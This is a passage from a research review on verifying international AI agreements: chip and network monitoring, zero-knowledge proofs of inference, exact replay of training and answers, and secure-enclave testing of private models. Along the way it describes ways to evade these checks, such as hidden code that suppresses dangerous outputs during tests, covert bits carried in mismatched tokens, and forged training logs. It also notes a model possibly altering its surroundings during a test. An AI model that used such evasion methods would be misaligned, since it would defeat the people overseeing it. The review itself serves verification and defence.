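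### Chips, people and neutral ground

A secret data centre would escape all of these checks, since nobody would have installed a tap there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the verifier check both that the declared uses of chips are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The RAND working paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers activity on the scale of thousands of chips running for months.

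They propose six layers of verification that are largely independent of one another:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what each chip did;
- network taps, with analysis of the traffic;
- sensors such as power meters, whose readings should match the work that the developer declared;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the ordinary work of intelligence agencies.

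Ideally, each layer would be enough alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the three technical layers until substantial research and building have been done. Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

For a withheld model, the layers that rely on people look stronger than their position at the end of the list suggests. A company gains little from a secret model unless its staff use it, and everyone who uses it is a potential witness. The people who told the journalist Mills about models kept inside OpenAI and Anthropic had no formal protection, which a treaty could provide. Relying on witnesses would be much harder if a state kept a model within a small military unit.

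Like compute accounting, power meters and taps would expose a second pretraining run, but a few days of extra reinforcement learning on the declared model might be below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

In the simplest version of Scher and Thiergart's comparison between the tested model and the one in use, a secure enclave would sign a statement containing the fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test. Enclaves in everyday use would do the same, and the verifier would check whether the fingerprints matched. A match would show that the deposited checkpoint is the one in use, at least on the chips that report. Chips that don't report could be running anything, so Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to count chips, track them through the supply chain and install cameras to ensure that none leave the building. They think tracking chips is more reliable than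 searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips.

They also suggest limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate at full speed but connect them to the rest of the data centre by a link that is fast enough for text but too slow for training. At 10 megabytes a second, the 128 chips would need 28 hours to send one full update to a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, and ordinary training requires an enormous number of updates. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The method's weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication. One group trained a 72-billion-weight model by compressing updates 146-fold and exchanging them only every thirty steps.

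In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will soon lose very little efficiency by spreading training over many sites. If they are right, low-bandwidth links would slow a secret training run but not prevent it, and inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Harack and colleagues' plan starts, like Cankaya's, with the developer's machines producing fingerprints of everything they do. The fingerprints could come from secure enclaves on the chips, from new devices in the network, or from both. Using both would mean that a cheat had to defeat two unrelated systems. The developer's secrets would then be sent, encrypted, for checking in a neutral data centre that the rival states build, maintain and guard together, which Cankaya's plan rules out.

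If every data centre has an auditing environment, inspectors must guard many rooms where the verifier's computers handle secret models, and Cankaya concedes that more sites mean more places for a leak. A single neutral site would be easier to protect, but it would hold material from every developer, and some country would have to host it.

Harack and colleagues also consider enclosures of different sizes around the chips. A network tap records only what crosses the enclosure's boundary. If the boundary is the wall of the building, the verifier needs few taps but can't see whether the chips inside are training something. If it surrounds each pod, the verifier sees more but must guard many more cables. Small enclosures might suit armed forces, which won't want inspectors to know where their machines are. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers, which both sides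 could inspect before an army moved them to an undisclosed place.

Both sides would inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously, because it could be altered after the inspection. They would also examine the code. This is difficult when the verifier wants to keep its test questions secret, because the developer must then run a program it has not seen on the model, its most valuable file. Harack and colleagues propose meta-evaluations, which are ways to demonstrate that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else. They want open projects to develop these methods and acknowledge that the methods may never be perfect.

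### Proofs in place of a shared room

All of these designs need a room or a chip that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need. The developer would rerun the calculation on its own machines and send the verifier a mathematical proof that it was correct, without giving the verifier access to the weights.

Most of the calculation in a language model consists of adding up long lists of products. Many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol, which is easiest to follow in a small example. Suppose the developer claims that the function g(x, y) = 3 + 2x + y + 4xy adds up to 22 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The values are 3, 4, 5 and 10.) The verifier asks for the sum over y with x left open, and the developer sends 7 + 8x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 7 + 15 = 22, which matches the claim. It then picks a random number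 for x, say 5, which makes 7 + 8x equal 47, and asks for g with x fixed at 5 and y left open. The developer sends 13 + 21y. Trying y = 0 and y = 1 gives 13 + 34 = 47, which also matches. Finally, the verifier picks y = 2, gets 55, and checks that g(5, 2) is 55.

A developer who claimed that the sum was 23 would have to send a false formula at the start. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so when the verifier picks x at random from billions of possibilities, the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value, and the developer has to lie again in the next round. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. The last lie fails when the verifier compares it with the value of g at a single point, which is the only value of g the verifier needs. In a real proof, the developer commits to the weights beforehand and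 uses that commitment to prove the value of g at that point. Zero-knowledge systems also mask the intermediate numbers, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights from them.

The method saves the verifier a lot of work but adds a lot for the developer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the developer has to convert the calculation into exact arithmetic with large whole numbers, which AI chips are badly suited to, and account for every intermediate value. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments), producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, in which the proof took 388 seconds to generate and 2.4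 seconds to check.

Newer systems are much faster, though not all of them keep the model secret.

| System | Model | Time on one chip | Seconds per 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 392 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 23 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 9 | Yes |

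In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates that his system takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but at public chip prices a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about six cents. The code is public, so others can test the claim. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is about a week at 3,000 checks a day. He recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, so it is unsuitable for depositing an unreleased model.

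FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, comes closer to what a verifier of unreleased models needs. According to Solberg, who compares it with his own system, it hides the weights, and its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. It normally proves only that the last token in each stretch of 1,024 was the model's top choice, whereas Sable covers every token of the reply. One FlashProve commitment to the weights serves at most 688,127 batches, which would last about fifteen years at 3,000 checks a day in batches of 24. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol correct in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out. This matters because earlier proof systems have contained mistakes that allowed a developer to prove false statements.

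The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model, but Xia and colleagues point out that the claim comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to the whole calculation in a few milliseconds. Its proofs include some of the model's weights, so it has the same problem as Sable.

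Even at zkLLM's speed, a verifier that checks only a sample of answers wouldn't need many chips. One chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could supply 3,000. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of his reference fleet, would limit the false share to 0.028%. For a model a hundred times larger, he multiplies the proving time by ten, because zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of model size. Nobody has shown that this trend continues beyond 13 billion weights, and a much larger model wouldn't fit on the chip he assumes. The common objection that these proofs take too much computation mostly applies to proving every answer rather than a sample.

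The remaining obstacles have more to do with what the proofs cover. The proofs work on whole numbers, but companies run their models with rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model, which changes it slightly. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. On two other models, Solberg found that scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than two points. To prove which model its researchers use, the company would therefore have to make them use the converted version. Most systems also require the developer to reveal the model's architecture (such as its number of layers), which is often a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture, but only for image-recognition networks.

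*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that lets an auditor choose a text and have the developer prove how well a committed checkpoint predicts it. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-weight model, not counting some of the operations. A verifier could use this to check that a sealed file contains a competent model, not junk, without opening it. Proving how a model was produced is much harder. One step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

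### False alarms, cost and readiness

Checks can fail for innocent reasons, such as a flipped bit in memory. If one check in 10,000 did so, a verifier relying on 3,000 checks a day would get roughly 110 false alarms a year. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical faults, and agreeing beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that always end in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps.

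More checks would solve part of the problem. If the parties tolerate one unexplained failure in 3,000 checks, the upper bound on the share of false records rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and they would need about 4,700 checks to bring it back down. Repeated failures from one pod, or under one label in the manifest, would still stand out. But a cheat would no longer have to fear the first failure, and Cankaya's hope of cheap deterrence depends on that fear.

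The replays would cost almost nothing, since 3,000 checks a day is one request in nearly six million. Most of the money would go on taps, guards, sensors and shielding. Cankaya thinks the equipment has to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, for companies and governments to accept it. At 2025 prices, his reference fleet of 200,000 H100 chips costs about $6 billion, so the ideal would be less than about $60 million. In his estimate for the taps, he assumes that total traffic on the monitored cables is at most a hundred times the traffic of ordinary requests, and he lists what flows on those cables as an open question.

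Opinions on readiness differ, partly because people are assessing different things. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the network devices in as little as several months. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months of a decision, which means doing the engineering beforehand. Some parts don't exist yet. For example, the system needs a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has built one as a fixed circuit.

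According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The first pilots are under way. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would profit from a verification regime, so the failures the attackers publish will be better evidence than either firm's own account of its progress.

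## Experiments on proving that a checkpoint is the real one

Most of the designs above depend on replay at some point. Since 2021 researchers have been testing whether a replay can show that a checkpoint is genuine, mostly with models far smaller than a deposit scheme would cover. The experiments address the first three authenticity questions: whether the file is the declared one, whether it came from the declared training, and whether staff use it.

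### Matching the file

Fingerprinting a checkpoint is quick. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) found that a computer with Apple's M3 chip took about 15 seconds to fingerprint an eight-billion-weight model and its training state, which together total roughly 96 gigabytes. At that speed, a two-terabyte file would take about five minutes.

A copy of the weights is enough to run a model but not to continue its training. The usual training method also keeps two running averages for every weight, which record how that weight has been changing. The training state described in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also includes the state of the random-number generator, the current place in the data, and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment. Without these, a replay can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible. A verifier who may want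 to check the training later therefore has to ask for fingerprints of the complete state from the start, and the developer has to store about three times as much data as for the weights alone. The 2,400 hourly checkpoints in the earlier example would grow from 4.8 to more than 14 petabytes.

### Why the same calculation can give different answers

Comparing fingerprints works only if two honest parties get results that match to the last bit, and results from AI chips often don't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, loses the second 0.4 the same way, and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

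An AI chip adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it calculates, and it splits the additions among many small units. How it groups them depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests that the chip is processing together. Different groupings can give slightly different results, usually too close to notice. But when two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always had to take the likeliest word.

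Training makes the problem worse, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with identical software, data order and random seed. Runs on the same type of chip matched exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on. An auditor who repeated the training on a different type of chip would get a completely different fingerprint, and an honest developer would appear to have cheated.

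### Where the checkpoint came from

The first methods for proving a model's origin allowed for these small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to settle disputes over stolen models. A model's owner would keep a log of its training, including the starting weights, the data used at each step, and the weights saved along the way. In a dispute, a judge would rerun some of the steps and check whether the resulting weights were close to the logged ones. A thief with only the final weights would have no log, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging one would take at least as much computation as training, because it is hard to run training backwards from its result. Other researchers later forged logs that passed the check.

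Even a sound version would have been designed to catch a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer with something to hide has already paid for the real run and may be willing to pay again to make a false log look right. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore wanted a proof that would hold against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier has to establish that the checkpoints resulted from that data, and that honest training on any other dataset could not have produced the same final weights.

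Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may examine the weights, data and code, and that the developer trusts it to protect them. They leave confidentiality to later work, but suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with only fingerprints exchanged beforehand. This is close to the auditing environment in Cankaya's design. Without something like it, Choi and colleagues' method is better suited to verification by a national regulator than by a rival state.

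To stop a developer from making up a convenient history afterwards, the scheme fixes the random choices in training before it starts. The developer calculates a seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a short number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single letter in one document produces a different seed and a completely different order. The verifier needs only the documents' fingerprints to recalculate the seed.

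Next the verifier has to check that training followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. They measure the advantage by subtracting the model's loss on a passage from its average loss on text it has never seen. In an invented example, the model's average loss on unseen text is 3.20. Its loss on a passage from the seventh stretch of training is 3.20 at the sixth checkpoint, 3.12 at the seventh and 3.17 at the eighth. The advantage therefore rises from 0 to 0.08 and then falls to 0.03, which fits the claim that the model saw the passage just before the seventh checkpoint. If a company trained on virology texts and later declared a dataset without them, the checkpoints would carry traces of a different training order from the one the declared data implies.

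The researchers trained GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints for the tests. They also tested public checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights, and the effect was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the adjustments to the weights are smaller. Checking 1% of the data was enough, and took about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any stretches that the verifier decided to rerun.

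When Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the training data in one stretch, the test's results differed consistently from those of an honest run. A verifier could use this to catch a developer that skipped some of the safety material it claimed to have trained a model on.

This test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to look for. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch of training, the traces of the declared text looked normal. They did notice that the weights had moved unusually far, and rerunning the stretch gave different weights from the reported ones. But they concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of undeclared data confined to a few stretches. A virology collection could be small beside the rest of a frontier model's training text, so the checks could miss the kind of lie that would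 worry a verifier most.

### Repeating training exactly

If two parties could reproduce each other's training to the last bit, the verifier could drop the allowance for small differences and compare fingerprints. Srivastava and colleagues found a way to reproduce training this exactly across different types of chip. Their scheme is "optimistic" because nobody checks the training unless a customer becomes suspicious and brings in an auditor.

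The trainer calculates with about 16 digits and rounds each intermediate result to about seven. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding removes nearly all of them, except when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both machines round to whole numbers and the trainer's chip produces 2.4999 where the auditor's produces 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor uses the log to round them the same way.

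Srivastava and colleagues tested this method by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare and training a 23-million-weight image-recognition network from scratch. Training gave identical weights on every pairing of the three chip types. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, as proof-of-learning would. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Copying the log gives a dishonest trainer some choice over borderline values. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that the trainer could use this to plant a particular behaviour in the model, but they recommend more research.

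To find where a dispute began, both sides arrange the fingerprints of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, the kind of tree described earlier. If the top fingerprints match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two sides compare the fingerprints one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat. With 2,400 hourly checkpoints, about twelve comparisons lead to the first hour on which they disagree. A judge then reruns only that hour to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of the tree loses the dispute.

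But the auditor has to repeat the whole training run before any of this can start. For a frontier model, that means a second cluster of similar size running for months. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

*Verde* also compares complete runs, but it doesn't require a trusted auditor. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and the result is correct if at least one of them is honest. If their results differ, each trainer reports the fingerprints of, say, 20 checkpoints to a referee. The trainers rerun the first stretch on which they differ, saving checkpoints more often, until they have isolated one training step. The reruns add less than 6% to the original work. The trainers then list fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee recomputes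 the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs don't, which shows who is wrong. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

Honest trainers with different chips also have to get the same results, so Arun and colleagues rewrote the standard operations to add numbers in a fixed order. This slows training by an amount that depends heavily on the hardware. Training a one-billion-weight Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on an older, smaller chip, and fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on an A100 took 126% longer. Each test used a single chip and a more precise number format than companies commonly use for large models.

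The three clusters in Cankaya's auditing environment could serve as Verde's trainers for short stretches of a run. The referee would accept the correct result as long as at least one cluster was sound. If someone had compromised all three, it would approve a false result.

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a one-billion-weight model whose entire training, from the random starting weights to the final checkpoint, anyone can reproduce exactly. Its developers published a fingerprint for every step. Making the training reproducible meant that the main calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, the developers trained the model on about a tenth of the four trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores worse on standard tests. The model shows that a complete training run can be reproduced exactly, although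 a commercial developer would be unlikely to accept the slowdown.

*ReplayAudit* checks fine-tuning runs by repeating only a sample of the steps. The developer seals the records of the whole run before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps to the last bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

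Sampling works less well here than it did for a data centre's daily traffic, because there are so few records. In a run of 200 steps, ten random checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten false steps, and a 5% chance of finding a single false one. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps where the model's loss or weights had changed unusually. This group included 9 of 15 steps in which they had altered the size of the adjustments, but only 1 of 15 steps they had skipped. The targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time than purely random ones in two tests with altered steps, but 38% more time with skipped steps. The savings are optimistic, since Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing where the false steps were.

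Their auditor sees the weights and data, like the one in proof-of-training-data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs to tie each update to declared data, but proofs of training are still very slow.

### The model that staff use

Replaying answers is simpler than replaying training because each answer is short and independent of the others. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the obvious check, which is to run the declared model again with the recorded random seed and count the tokens that differ. The verifier can give the model the finished text and calculate in one pass what the model would have picked at each position, instead of generating the answer word by word.

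Counting alone treats a near-tie and a wildly unlikely word as the same error. The method of Karvonen and colleagues also measures how wrong a token is. To pick a token, a model gives each candidate a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and takes the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers, so only the scores can differ. Suppose "harbour" has the verifier's highest total, 5.31, but the log shows that the model chose "port", which has a total of 5.30. The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If the log shows "spoon", with a total of 2.10, the gap is 3.21 and something is wrong. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs.

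Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. When both sides were honest, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. In one faulty set-up, they rounded the weights to four bits each, which the method could detect almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Detecting a subtler change, rounding the model's working memory to eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

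The method was weaker when the honest machines varied. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the differences between two types of chip were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier could detect the change by using the same chips and software as the developer, or by giving more weight to rare large gaps.

A second version compares the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it holds at each token. The developer saves a compressed copy of the list, and the verifier recalculates it. Two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit weights. *TOPLOC* (2025) had already cut the storage for such records by a factor of more than 1,000 relative to the full lists, and the new method needed 25% to 75% less data than *TOPLOC*. Matching internal states show that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, so a verifier would also want the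 token check.

Karvonen and colleagues did not plant the fault from the earlier example, where a company deposits its March checkpoint but uses an April version with more reinforcement learning. Four-bit rounding is a small change to a model, so a month of further training ought to be easier to detect on the tasks it was meant to improve, but it might be nearly undetectable on everything else. A verifier would therefore have to sample the tasks the company trained the new version for, and nobody has measured how many tokens that would take.

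A mismatch may also come from an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its service for weeks with a bug that stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens. During that time, a replay with the correct software would have shown a mismatch, even if the company had deposited the right model and believed it was running that model.

Every difference that a verifier excuses as rounding gives a dishonest developer some freedom. In the worst case, a token that doesn't match could carry about 17 bits of a hidden message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes removing this freedom by making the replay exact. It argues that the calculations aren't random but are determined by a few facts that the developer can record: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is divided among the chips, the software versions,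 and how many requests the chips process together at each step. The developer doesn't have to slow anything down. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

When Cankaya held these facts constant, repeated runs gave identical results, even on different chips of the same type. The number of other requests affected the results, but their content didn't. The only differences between repeated runs came from a few routines for heavily rounded weights. These routines add partial results in whatever order the chip finishes them. A developer could avoid this by choosing other routines.

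Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts, on an ordinary processor, exactly what several types of Nvidia chip will calculate. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, the program matched all 71 million values in one test of the most complicated part of the calculation. A verifier could therefore check a developer's answers without owning the same chips. He estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the program's overhead. These could replace some of the AI chips in his auditing environment, although a modern server processor isn't easy to inspect either.

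An exact replay also lets rounding errors serve as evidence of unreported work. If a chip handled nine requests when the log shows eight, its answers would often differ from the replay in their last digits. The difference won't always appear, because neighbouring batch sizes can produce identical results, and in long texts the effect may disappear while the chip is reading the prompt.

Other evidence suggests that exact replay will be harder in practice. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeat runs matched token for token, even though the model, input and system stayed the same. The experiment may have used routines of the kind that Cankaya would avoid. If a real system failed as often, 3,000 checks a day would produce 600 false alarms. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of things to record, including the order of requests, the state of the software's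 cache and the version of the chip's driver, and warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match. A complete record does help to explain a mismatch that might otherwise lead to an accusation of cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary when chips and software vary. Cankaya assumes the developer must keep and disclose the right records. A treaty could require this, so exact replay looks like the better goal for a deposit scheme, with statistical checks used when the records are incomplete.

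### The distance from full size

The table compares the largest language model in each experiment with the trillion-weight model used as an example in earlier sections.

| Source | What it tested | Largest language model | Times smaller than a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Identical fine-tuning on different chips | 117 million weights | 8,500 |
| Choi and colleagues | Traces of the training data | 1 billion | 1,000 |
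| *OPEN-1B* | Exact reproduction of a complete training run | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Cankaya | Exact prediction of a chip's calculations | 4 billion | 250 |
| Arun and colleagues | Speed of fine-tuning with additions in a fixed order | 8 billion | 125 |
| Xia and colleagues | Exact replay of fine-tuning steps | 14 billion | 70 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Statistical checks of answers | 30 billion | 33 |
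| *Seal, Then Sample* | Cryptographic proof of sampled parts of an answer | 70 billion | 14 |

The last entry comes from a single run. The researchers divided the calculation of one answer into 163 parts and proved five of them, which took 13.9 hours after 5.4 hours of preparation. If only one part were false, a sample of five would have a 3% chance of including it.

The gap in training compute is wider than the number of weights suggests, because larger models are also trained on far more text. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and OPEN-1B took about 2.4 × 10^21. The example run of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP is about 36,000 times larger than OPEN-1B's. The draft treaty wouldn't require a report for either of the two smaller runs.

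Developers' unwillingness may be as much of an obstacle as the size of their models. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes routines for its V4 models that give the same result however many requests the chips process together, with little loss of speed. He notes that developers of the largest models already prefer training routines that give repeatable results, because such routines make training more stable and easier to reproduce. If so, some companies have done part of the work for their own reasons. Cankaya's program doesn't yet cover training, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most frontier models do.

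Even if training were exactly repeatable, the verifier would need as much computation to repeat it as the developer used. Repeating an hour of training on 10,000 chips would take an hour on another 10,000. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a disputed stretch on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier has less to check. If the developer saved a checkpoint for every minute of a disputed hour, a verifier with 100 chips could replay one minute in about 100 minutes, assuming that the model fits on them and the work divides evenly. But if only one of the sixty minutes was false, a verifier that picked one at random would have a one in sixty chance of finding it.

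None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning. The model produces much of its own training data as it trains, so nobody can fix the data or its order in advance, and Choi and colleagues say that their seed doesn't work there. A verifier would have to reproduce the model's answers exactly, then their scores, and then the changes to the weights. If thezvi is right that OpenAI's recent progress came almost entirely from post-training, a verifier would most need to check the part of training with the least evidence that checking works.

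## Trials of testing private models inside secure enclaves

Replaying a model's work requires its weights, so the developer has to put them on a machine and trust that they won't leak. One candidate is the secure enclave, which cloud companies already rent out. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported three attempts to test a language model inside one. In each, they aimed to hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer.

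### From the chip's key to a joint test

The owner of a rented computer could read everything the customer puts on it, or could pretend to run the customer's program while running something else. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both risks.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates to confirm that each public key belongs to a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, the protection fails.

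Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops, so a technician who had copied the memory should be unable to read the copy. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption doesn't prevent the machine's owner from loading the wrong program, so the enclave also has to prove what it is running. As it starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. Enclaves commonly fold these fingerprints into a running value, the measurement:

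m_new = H(m_old ∘ H(next layer))

H and ∘ mean the same as in the earlier formula for the training seed. A change to any layer changes the final measurement. The chip signs the measurement with its private key, and the signed report is the attestation.

A measurement is useful only if the person reading it knows which software produces it. Publishing the source code isn't quite enough, because ordinary tools can turn the same source into slightly different files, for instance by recording the time of day in them. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the published source gets an identical file and the same measurement. A verifier can rebuild the software itself or rely on others to do so. If many people rebuild it, one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

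Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers of software, such as the processor's built-in code, because their source is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud provider can't target one customer with a special version. The attestation also shows which version the chip is running, and a verifier can reject old versions with known flaws.

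Suppose an inspectorate wants to put secret questions to a company's secret model. With these parts, the test could run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the software. Each reads it, rebuilds it and notes the measurement it should produce.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the measurement and a public key that it has just created. The random number shows that the attestation isn't a recording of an earlier one.
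4. Each side checks the manufacturer's signature, the random number and the measurement. Only then does the company send its weights and the inspectorate its questions, over a channel tied to the new key so that no other machine can read them.
5. Both sides approve the test. The enclave runs it, sends out the agreed result and shuts down.

A company that hosts the enclave could switch it off when a test is going badly, so an agreement would have to treat an unexplained shutdown as a refusal to be tested.

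The attestation describes the software as it was when it loaded. If the operating system accepted remote logins, an administrator could change the program afterwards without changing the signed measurement. Builders of enclave software therefore remove remote login, keyboard and screen, and restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a dangerous model tried to alter its surroundings during a test, the measurement would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That would require measuring the software throughout the test, not only when it loads.

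### Code that neither side wants to show

Reading all the code together is realistic for a short program. In a real test, though, the company's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and the tester's grading code may reveal what the tester is looking for.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out part of its code. Any program for running a model is made up of publicly known elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The enclave checks that the hidden code calls only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The tester doesn't learn how the company combined the operations, but can be fairly sure that the hidden code won't copy the test questions to the company.

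The list of approved operations protects the test questions better than it protects the authenticity of the answers. Hidden code could use only approved additions and multiplications to lower the scores of dangerous words before the model picks one. The model would seem well-behaved to the tester, and every check would pass. To confirm that the answers are authentic, a verifier would have to read the code that turns scores into words, even if the rest stays hidden.

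### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, ran the first trial in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, more than a test of the hardware.

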